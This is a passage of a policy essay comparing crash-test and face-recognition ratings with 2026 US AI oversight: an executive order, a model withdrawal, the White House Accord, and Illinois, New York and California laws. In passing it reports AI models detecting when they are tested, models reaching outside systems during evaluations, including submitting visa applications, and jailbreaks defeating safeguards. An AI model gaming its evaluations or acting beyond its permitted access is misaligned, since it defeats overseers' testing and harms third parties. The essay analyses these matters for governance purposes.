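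Euro NCAP, which European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support, has given cars stars for safety since 1997. It tests cars in frontal and side crashes, measures how badly a car's front would injure a pedestrian, and gives credit for technology such as automatic braking. When it published its first results, carmakers complained that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants. Volvo's S40 did so five months later. The Rover 100, whose design dated from 1980, got one star. Its sales collapsed and Rover stopped making it within the year, although a car that old would not have lasted much longer anyway.

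Ratings are only worth following if well-rated cars protect people in real crashes. Comparing death rates can mislead, because careful drivers may prefer safe cars. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, reduced this problem by studying crashes between two cars. Both cars are in the same collision, so the driver's caution matters much less. The rated car's relative risk is the number of crashes that injure its driver divided by the number that injure the other driver, with crashes that injure both counted in each total. If the totals are 160 and 200, the relative risk is 0.8, so the rated car's driver has a 20% lower risk of injury. Researchers still have to allow for weight, since a heavy car protects its own occupants partly by putting the people in the other car at greater risk.

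Lie and Tingvall found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in severe and fatal crashes than cars with two stars or no rating. The link did not hold for every model, and there was no clear difference for minor injuries. *Developments in car crash safety*, by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, later analysed 202,360 Swedish two-car crashes. The risk of death was 40% (±16 percentage points) lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of permanent impairment was 42% (±4 percentage points) lower.

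American evidence points the same way. In 2012 IIHS introduced a "small overlap" test, in which a car travelling at 40 mph hits a barrier with only the outer quarter of its front, much as when a car clips a tree. Such an impact often misses the main beams that absorb energy. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (IIHS, 2023) found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a reported frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, using data from 2012 to 2020 and adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver characteristics. For vehicles rated acceptable, the reduction was 11%, so the last step up to "good" seems to have added little.

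The 12% reduction covers all frontal crashes because American records don't identify small overlap ones. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and accounted for the whole reduction, the risk of death in them fell by nearly half. Well-rated vehicles may also have had other safety improvements, in which case the test caused less of the reduction.

### Designing to the test

In the programme's early days, about 10% of the vehicles IIHS tested rated good and 40% rated poor. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of which then rated good. IIHS had tested only the driver's side, so in 2016 it crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings.

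IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one of the seven SUVs, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. Three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the Toyota RAV4's cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened. On the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. Some of the SUVs looked the same on both sides even with their bumper covers removed, so an inspector could not have seen the difference.

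IIHS shares some of the blame, since it had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. Drivers often travel without a front passenger, but more than 1,600 front passengers died in American frontal crashes in 2014.

The lopsided cars are also the best evidence that the rating changed designs. If makers had been strengthening their cars for some other reason, such as cheaper steel, they would have had no reason to strengthen only the driver's side. Results from an older IIHS test, in which 40% of the car's front hits the barrier, support this. The RAV4 and the Honda CR-V both did well when IIHS ran that test on the passenger's side. Other countries use a similar test, and in some of them the driver sits on the right, so makers of global models had to protect both sides. By contrast, IIHS said of the small overlap test that "we're the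 only organization conducting the test", so no foreign version gave makers a reason to protect the passenger's side.

IIHS then required a good or acceptable passenger-side result for its highest award. The Day's *Passenger side protection added to IIHS safety qualifications* reports that 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned good ratings, and by 2023 almost every vehicle did so on both sides. IIHS might have avoided the problem by choosing the side at random for each test.

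Volkswagen did something much worse when it programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test. The software detected the test partly from the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. It turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted two Volkswagens with portable instruments and found that both exceeded the limit many times over on ordinary roads. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, when American regulators were refusing to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

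The emissions test was a legal requirement, not a public ranking, but a ranking would have been just as easy to fool. The SUV makers had at least made drivers safer, whereas Volkswagen's software reduced emissions only in the laboratory. AI models are more like the diesels than the SUVs, since some can detect when they are being tested without being programmed to do so. European regulators were already developing tests on real roads, where software has fewer signs of a test to detect, and they set binding limits for those tests after the fraud became public.

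### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST's face recognition programme is the closest precedent for scoring AI, because the products it ranks are AI systems. A developer submits an algorithm, and NIST runs it on photographs the developer has never seen, then publishes the results under the developer's name. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) describes a programme that runs continuously and, in its main tracks, accepts one submission from each developer every four months. This limit makes it hard for a developer to improve its rank by submitting many slightly different versions.

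NIST tests face recognition software on two tasks. In one-to-one matching, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a traveller's face is checked against a passport. In one-to-many matching, it searches a database for a face. The software can miss a true match (a false negative) or match two different people (a false positive). A stricter cut-off for declaring a match produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so NIST holds the rate of one error steady and compares algorithms on the other.

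NIST (2018) tested 127 algorithms on 26.6 million photographs. The share of searches that failed to return the right person was 0.2%, down from 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, errors in searches of police mugshots fell by another factor of five between 2020 and 2025, and the best system in 2025 missed about one correct match in 2,000.

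Those are good photographs. The best mugshot system missed one match in 30 when it compared pictures from a kiosk with visa photographs, and blurred surveillance images are harder still to match. By March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests after mistaken matches had been documented in the United States. Police often made the errors worse by ignoring other evidence, which no test of an algorithm can measure.

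### The 2019 findings and what vendors did

In December 2019 NIST published results for 189 face recognition algorithms by race, age and sex. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data matters. In searches of mugshots, Black women had the highest rates of false positives, though not with every algorithm. The fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate.

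Carrier Management (2019) noted that Amazon was missing from the ranking because it had not submitted an algorithm, and that the software tested differed from what companies sell. Developers can hide weaknesses by staying out of a voluntary ranking, but they can't stay out if the tester buys the product from a dealer.

Vendors' next versions had mixed results. VentureBeat's *NIST benchmarks show facial recognition technology still struggles to identify Black faces* compared two algorithms from each of several companies, in most cases one from before the report and one from after. Rank One Computing's had improved for every group. TrueFace's had become worse at telling Black women apart, and NtechLab's had become worse at telling Black men apart. Half a year is a short time to retrain and resubmit a product, so this is weak evidence about the longer run.

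The Federation of American Scientists looked at eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions over several years. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One narrowed the gaps in false matches by region of birth, sex and age. SenseTime's gaps widened, and the other four companies had mixed results. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a leading face recognition company, told the researchers that NIST's evaluations had helped the company find and reduce certain racial differences. This is direct evidence that testing changed a product, although NIST could have achieved the same effect by giving the company its results privately.

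Large gaps between demographic groups remain. In NIST's March 2025 results, the top algorithm falsely matched West African women over 65 about 358 times as often as Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Ratios this large are partly noise, because small groups give uncertain estimates and some photographs are labelled with the wrong name. Klare estimated the difference between racial groups at about 1.5 times in practice. A ratio can also stay high while false matches fall for every group. If they fall from 100 to 10 per million for one group and from 1,000 to 100 per million for another, the second group's rate is still ten times the first's, but it has 900 fewer false matches per million than before.

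### Who leads in 2026

NIST has run more than 350 algorithms through its one-to-one test. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* lists QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics among the most accurate in March 2026. By August the leaders were so close on the older tests that they were competing on difficult images and demographic differences instead (Singal, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, 2026). The demographic differences persisted in September (Singal, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, 2026).

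That month a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose to near the top of the one-to-many ranking (Singal, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*, 2026). A blind public test lets a newcomer get noticed without a famous name. In October NIST began requiring new entrants to the one-to-many test to first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching (Singal, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, 2026).

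Vendors use their ranks to sell. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) issued a press release in August about its "top performance" in the one-to-many test, presumably because customers care about the results. But a company can choose the figure that suits it. In 2022 Corsight announced that it had equal false match rates across Black and white test groups. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that, on a broader NIST measure, Corsight's algorithm produced about 20 times as many false matches for the worst-served group as the average across groups.

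### Publication or progress?

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) credits NIST's tests with "propelling advances", including smaller demographic gaps. Falling error rates alone don't prove that the tests caused the progress. NIST had already published comparisons in 2010 and 2014, but the failure rate fell only from 5% to 4% between them. The twentyfold improvement came after developers adopted convolutional neural networks, which were also greatly improving image recognition in fields where NIST didn't rank developers. Publication may have helped the technique spread. By 2018 about 25 developers had beaten the best algorithm of 2014, and the rest could see from the published scores how far behind they were.

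A separate audit gives a better comparison. In 2018 the *Gender Shades* study named three companies whose software often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women in photographs. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested those companies' software and tested that of two companies the first study had not named.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
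|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% |

All five companies could have used the same advances in machine learning, but the three that had received the bad publicity did best. Microsoft rebalanced its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Five companies is a small sample, nobody knows how Kairos and Amazon would have scored the first time, and the named companies may have tuned their software to this particular test. I would still give this evidence more weight than NIST's long downward curve, which has no comparison group.

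### AI safety scores

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium best known for measuring how fast computers run AI, launched a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It sends a chatbot 12,000 secret prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm, hate and privacy, and other AI models judge whether the answers are acceptable. MLCommons publishes another 12,000 prompts for practice. The grade depends on how the chatbot compares with a reference system based on smaller open-weight models. A "good" chatbot gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as the reference, a "very good" one gives fewer than half as many, and an "excellent" one gives them less than 0.1% of the time.

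In the first results, models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft received "very good", OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model received "good", and no model received "excellent". The only "poor" grade went to OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI. The prompts were single messages without jailbreaks, so the grades didn't measure how models respond to determined attackers or whether agents leak client records while doing a job.

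In 2026 MLCommons announced a wider scheme, the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, whose backers include KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers will be able to use private benchmarks before release, first for practice and then for an official result. MLCommons plans to turn the results into a risk label that purchasing staff and other non-specialists can read. It presents the programme as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no limits on a model's behaviour.

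The members that fund MLCommons include companies whose models it grades. These companies provide technical help and access, but they also have an interest in a label that is easy to earn. Developers could also use the practice tests to tune a model to the style of the prompts without making it safer elsewhere.

There is little evidence so far that AILuminate grades have affected sales or led developers to change their models. MLCommons invites buyers to start using its labels when they assess vendors, which suggests that few do so yet. AI developers do respond to scores for coding and mathematics, which they feature prominently in launch announcements. The difference is probably that customers ask about those scores more than about AILuminate grades.

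Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on openness rather than safety, has also had a visible effect. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, partly because developers published information for the first time when the researchers asked for it. The average fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed the questions and the list of companies, so the fall is hard to interpret, but developers don't seem to have sustained the earlier improvement.

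### What makes a score work

Crash ratings gained authority when researchers checked them against injuries and deaths. Nobody has done this for an AI safety grade. A study would need records of real incidents and usage for each model version, because a popular model can have more incidents even if it is safer. Developers hold most of the usage figures and would have to share them.

The measure also has to stay the same for long enough to show a trend, but a test that every product passes no longer helps buyers choose between them. When nearly all cars did well on its older frontal test, IIHS kept that test and added the small overlap test. An AI tester could likewise keep some tasks fixed for several years while adding harder ones.

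Keeping test material secret matters more for AI than for cars. IIHS can publish the speed and angle of every crash test because a carmaker has to build a stronger car to pass, even if it strengthens only one side. An AI model can memorise published answers without becoming any safer. NIST's approach suits AI better because it describes the task publicly but keeps the test material hidden.

Buyers have to act on the scores as well. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes a police database that still ran a 2020 version of Cognitec's software. In NIST's tests, the company's false match rate for the worst-served group fell from 1.9% with a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% with one from 2024. These results were public, but the people whose faces the police were searching did not benefit from the improvement because the database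 still used the older software.

Car buyers who ignore a bad crash rating put themselves at risk, but a false face recognition match harms someone other than the system's buyer. Pedestrian safety also concerns people other than the buyer, and Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues, in *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*, attribute safer car fronts to regulation as well as consumer tests. In 2009 Euro NCAP merged its separate pedestrian score into the overall star rating, so a maker that wanted five stars had to protect people outside the car too. An AI label could similarly combine tests that buyers care about, such as those for data leaks, with tests of whether a model helps people build weapons. CAISI's published assessments of DeepSeek and GLM already cover several such risks together, though without a single grade. However, combined ratings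 are harder to check against real harm, and Kullgren and colleagues urge researchers to keep testing whether Euro NCAP's stars still predict injuries.

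## Voluntary commitments under government pressure in the United States

In 2026 the Trump administration tried to influence AI developers through a secret framework for reviewing models, private requests to individual companies, and promises that company chiefs signed alongside the president. These methods were nearly the opposite of crash ratings, which put pressure on carmakers because anyone can read them. Congress passed no law requiring any of these measures, so the year is a reasonable test of whether a government can set industry practice without a new statute, though officials did use an old one when they wanted a quick result.

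### The June order and its unpublished framework

Within hours of starting his second term, Trump rescinded a Biden order that had required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government, as Loesel (2026), of the free-market James Madison Institute, notes. By the spring of 2026 officials were reconsidering such oversight. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to a small group of partners because of the model's hacking ability. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to an essay in Just Security.

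Officials drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model. Trump pulled it hours before the signing ceremony in May, worried that it might slow American companies in their race with China. On 2 June, less than two weeks after the postponed ceremony (PBS, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026), he signed a version that cut the review to 30 days.

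Executive order 14409 requires the Treasury, the defence department, the National Security Agency and others to build a classified benchmark for models' hacking ability, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework for developers. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a developer can use the framework to find out whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The government may therefore get time to test the model and a say in who receives it first.

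The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI called it an important step, and that Google agreed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) was not sure that participation would stay optional, and asked whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates".

The White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August, but it has not published the text. On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies for details of the framework's contents, the companies taking part and its legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release these details.

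Some of this secrecy is sensible, because attackers might learn from published hacking tests. But that doesn't justify hiding the names of the companies, the length of a typical review or the legal basis. NIST publishes a description of the task even for its hidden face recognition tests, but a start-up that wants to meet the government's expectations for AI has no comparable description to work from.

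### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The government intervened before the framework was in place. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a publicly available version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to stop foreigners from using it. Anthropic withdrew both models and could not restore them until 1 July. Americans lost access too, probably because an online service can't easily check every user's nationality. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic".

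A report from Amazon that someone could jailbreak the model apparently triggered the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. This is a good objection, because UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has attacked, so a successful jailbreak alone would be grounds for withdrawing every model on the market. Transformer also pointed out that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which made it hard to tell whether the decision was a safety measure or a punishment.

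Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials seem not to have needed an export order this time, probably because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that launched first and dealt with the government's objections afterwards.

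### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* similarly describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. A licence requirement makes a company get permission before it sells something. If developers that skip the review risk losing their product for weeks, and those that cooperate let officials help choose their first customers, developers will behave much as if they needed a licence, whatever the order says about licensing.

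The case against this reading is mainly legal. A second essay in Just Security points out that the order describes participation as voluntary in both of its key provisions, and that the president couldn't have lawfully created a permit system without citing an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. It predicts that courts would immediately stop officials who tried to run one anyway. The export controls were a separate action under a different law, so they don't prove that the framework is compulsory. A licensing system also has an application, a decision and a right of appeal, and no one has shown that any of these exist here.

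The legal argument is probably right about what a court would decide, but it has limited practical importance. A court can only help a developer that sues, and the Fable 5 ban lasted 19 days. Frontier models stay at the frontier for a few months, so a developer could win its case after the model had lost most of its value. Suing would also annoy a government that buys the developer's products and controls its exports.

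Conner's label describes the pressure on developers better than it describes the procedure. A licensed drug company knows which trials it must run and what results it needs. An AI developer under this system knows that officials might object to a launch, but not what would satisfy them, so it has a reason to consult them early but its engineers don't know what to fix. Some people in the industry apparently noticed the difference. By late June, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some were yearning for Biden-style regulation.

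### The White House Accord

Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests. On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the main AI companies and published a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six people signed it with the president: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

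Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models. Smaller American developers and all Chinese developers are also outside it.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The Accord gave no dates, but the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, obtained some from the companies at a meeting on 3 December.

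| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop them from getting into systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How demanding the standards must be |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December | The team's size and powers |
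| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire by 31 December | Who qualifies, what criteria to use, and when to finish |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether anyone else sees the reports |

This structure closely resembles the one listed companies use for their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee on the board. The resemblance may be deliberate, since Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence who chairs the task force, used to run the US securities regulator. But American law makes the accounting version compulsory and requires companies to publish the auditor's opinion, and the PCAOB inspects the auditors. The Accord has no equivalent of these.

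### What an auditor could truthfully report

The Accord's wording matters most in the third layer. The outside auditor's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose the maker of the coding agent checks one run in every thousand for leaked client data. An auditor could confirm that the check happens as planned while the agent goes on leaking data in 12 of every 1,000 runs. To say anything useful about safety, the auditor would also have to judge whether the plan was good enough, and the Accord doesn't ask for that.

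The December statement describes the auditor's job differently. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model's safety is a much bigger task than checking that controls run as planned, and would need lasting access to the model. Officials may have meant to expand the auditor's role, or the wording may be a loose summary, so a company can choose the less demanding reading.

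The deadlines are also in an odd order. Each company hires its auditor by 31 December but has until 31 January to put in place the standards that the auditor might check. The board committee also aims to meet by 31 January, so it could review the company's compliance before an auditor has tested anything. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it has examined its controls.

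That would be a cynical way to comply, and some of the six companies will surely do better. But it will be hard to tell which, because the Accord sends the auditors' reports to the board and doesn't require companies to publish them or give them to the government. The task force could fix much of this without legislation by asking each company to name its auditor, disclose the fee and any other business between them, and publish the auditor's conclusions and a list of what the auditor was not allowed to see.

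### What became of the 2023 commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and eight more companies joined that September. The original text, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), contains eight promises, including internal and external red-teaming before release, protection of model weights against theft, ways for outsiders to report flaws, and public reports on what each significant new model could do. The companies meant to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

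Researchers later scored 16 companies that had signed the commitments, using what each had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Those 11 may still have protected their weights, because a company can have good security and say little about it. But outsiders get little assurance from a commitment they can't check, even if the company keeps it.

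Some lapses were easier to see, such as Google's delay in documenting Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Critics accused it of breaking its promise, while Google said the early version was experimental. Google faced no penalty. The administration that had collected the promises was out of office by then, and its successor had little interest in enforcing them.

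The commitments gave journalists and researchers a list of promises to hold companies to. Model cards and outside red-teaming became more common over the next two years, but it is hard to tell how much the commitments contributed, because the first companies to sign included some that were already doing such things. OpenAI, for example, had brought in outside red-teamers for GPT-4 before the White House asked companies to commit to the practice.

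Five of the six companies in the 2026 Accord, all except xAI, had also signed in 2023, so they have now promised the White House some form of outside scrutiny twice. The new version is better because it has dates and a named group of officials is meeting the companies to discuss them. But it is also narrower, because the Accord's reports go only to the board, whereas the 2023 companies promised to tell the public about their models' abilities and limits.

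### What companies have done so far

The June interventions produced the clearest changes in behaviour. Anthropic took two models off the market, and OpenAI held one series back from the public. Neither company would have acted when it did without the government's intervention, so these cases show that officials can alter a release without a new law.

It is unclear whether this made the models safer. Anthropic had already chosen to restrict Mythos in April, so the government was extending the existing practice of staged release to a reluctant company. A limited release can still help, because it gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers have the model. But the Fable 5 ban was not based on a test, so there was no result for Anthropic to improve or for the government to check before letting the models return.

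The task force took its first action after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It told developers to report such behaviour, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Anthropic announced on 9 October that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a real change in how a developer works, and it addresses the behaviour that the Accord's first layer describes. Government pressure may have helped, but Anthropic also had its own reasons to act, because its models had repeatedly ended up on other people's websites, including government ones.

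The other commitments are still promises, and none of their deadlines had arrived when the companies met the task force on 3 December. Hiring an auditor will also change some companies more than others. METR has reviewed Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk assessments since 2025, so either company could sign another contract with an assessor it already knows and change very little. A serious outside audit would be a much bigger step for Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, or for xAI, which SpaceX now owns, so those two companies will provide better evidence of whether the Accord had any effect.

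### Speed against permanence

Voluntary agreements can be reached faster than legislation. The administration had dated commitments within 65 days of signing the Accord, and the last of those dates falls 124 days after the signing. Congress has debated AI legislation for years. Voluntary agreements also let officials respond to a new problem, since a statute drafted in 2024 would probably not have mentioned models that escape their own safety tests. Victoria Espinel, whose Business Software Alliance represents major developers, praised the June order for its "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget.

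A voluntary scheme can also be a trial run for a compulsory one. The first Just Security essay argues that order 14409 lays the groundwork for mandatory review, above all a government benchmark for detecting when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, but is weak because it makes none of this binding. The chance to do a trial run is a good reason to start with a voluntary scheme, and to publish the results so that legislators can learn from them.

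The Accord has no penalties of its own, but the FTC, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force, could still enforce some of its commitments. The agency could act against a developer that advertised an independent audit but never had one, much as it did against TRUSTe. It would struggle to enforce a promise of "robust internal controls", because almost any company could claim to have those.

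The administration's other known means of enforcement is the export ban, which is too severe for officials to credibly threaten over a late audit report. That leaves it without a known moderate penalty, which most ordinary failures would call for. A regulator that could impose fines of various sizes could punish a company for hiring an auditor unlikely to challenge it, without taking the company's product away from every customer. Stratfor warned that restrictions like the ban could also slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad.

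These arrangements depend heavily on Trump's continued interest. He cancelled his predecessor's reporting rule on his first day, dropped a draft of his own order hours before he was due to sign it, and then signed a version with a third of the review time. Another president could end the task force and the framework as quickly, and would have no duty to follow up an accord that Trump signed personally. A company that hires an auditor for a year would lose little if that happened, but a company deciding whether to spend several years and many millions of dollars on verifiable records of its training runs has to consider whether federal officials will still want them when they are ready.

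## Laws that require testing or audit

A statute can bind companies that would never volunteer to be tested or audited, and it can stay in force after the officials who passed it have left office. How much it achieves depends on how legislators draft it.

Suppose legislators want to replace the health ministry's purchasing rule for coding agents with a duty on everyone who sells one. They have to decide:

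- which sellers must comply
- what an outsider must examine, such as the agent's behaviour or the company's procedures
- who does the checking, and who chooses and pays them
- what the checker compares the results with, such as a limit of two leaks in 1,000 runs or a policy the company wrote itself
- who gets to read the report
- what penalty a company faces if it fails or doesn't take part

One bad choice can cancel out several good ones. For example, a strict limit and an honest laboratory will achieve little if each seller can decide for itself that its product isn't a coding agent.

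### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers. The laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The largest developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Illinois defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A coding agent that leaked a hospital's records would normally fall outside these laws.

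California's SB 53 came first and has applied since January 2026. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), it lets companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, protects whistleblowers, and allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final law allows $1 million for a first violation, which the New York Law Journal (2025) calls modest. But it creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York could therefore add detail without passing another statute.

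Neither state requires an outside audit. California makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a company can comply by reporting that none did. Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The table compares the three laws with the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress.

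| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Not passed |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
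| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly audit and continuing assessment of risk |
| Compared with | – | – | The law's duties and the company's own framework | Federal minimum rules and an "acceptable" level of mitigation |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day; more for defying an emergency order |

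All four apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

### What an Illinois auditor has to do

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer in the state to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It entitles the auditor to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

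The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also name the people who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain what they reviewed and how. Within 30 days, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The White House Accord is much less demanding, since its auditors report only to the company's board.

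The main weakness, which the Accord shares, is that the company writes most of the requirements that the auditor checks. The statute lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, from risk thresholds to the security of model weights, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. An auditor could therefore report full compliance with a framework whose only promised test was 50 easy multiple-choice questions about biological weapons.

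The framework is public, though, and must explain how the company uses national and international standards, so a developer that ignored NIST's methods would have to do so publicly. The law also prohibits the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives an auditor a reason to compare public claims with internal test results.

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's findings, but a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the following year, as the factories in Gujarat could. Illinois has adopted none of the reforms that worked in Gujarat, such as random assignment of auditors, central payment and surprise re-checks.

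The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a company just above the revenue threshold takes in in less than 18 hours, so the fine alone won't deter it from skipping an audit. An audit at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels would cost at least that much. Few companies would openly skip the audit, though, because the attorney general could sue them in public and a later violation could cost $3 million. They would be more tempted to buy a quick audit from a lenient auditor. The statute requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the profession has yet to agree on any for the safety of frontier models.

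### Rules for the auditors themselves

California has started regulating auditors before it requires audits. On 9 September 2026 the governor signed two bills that had been under discussion since 2025.

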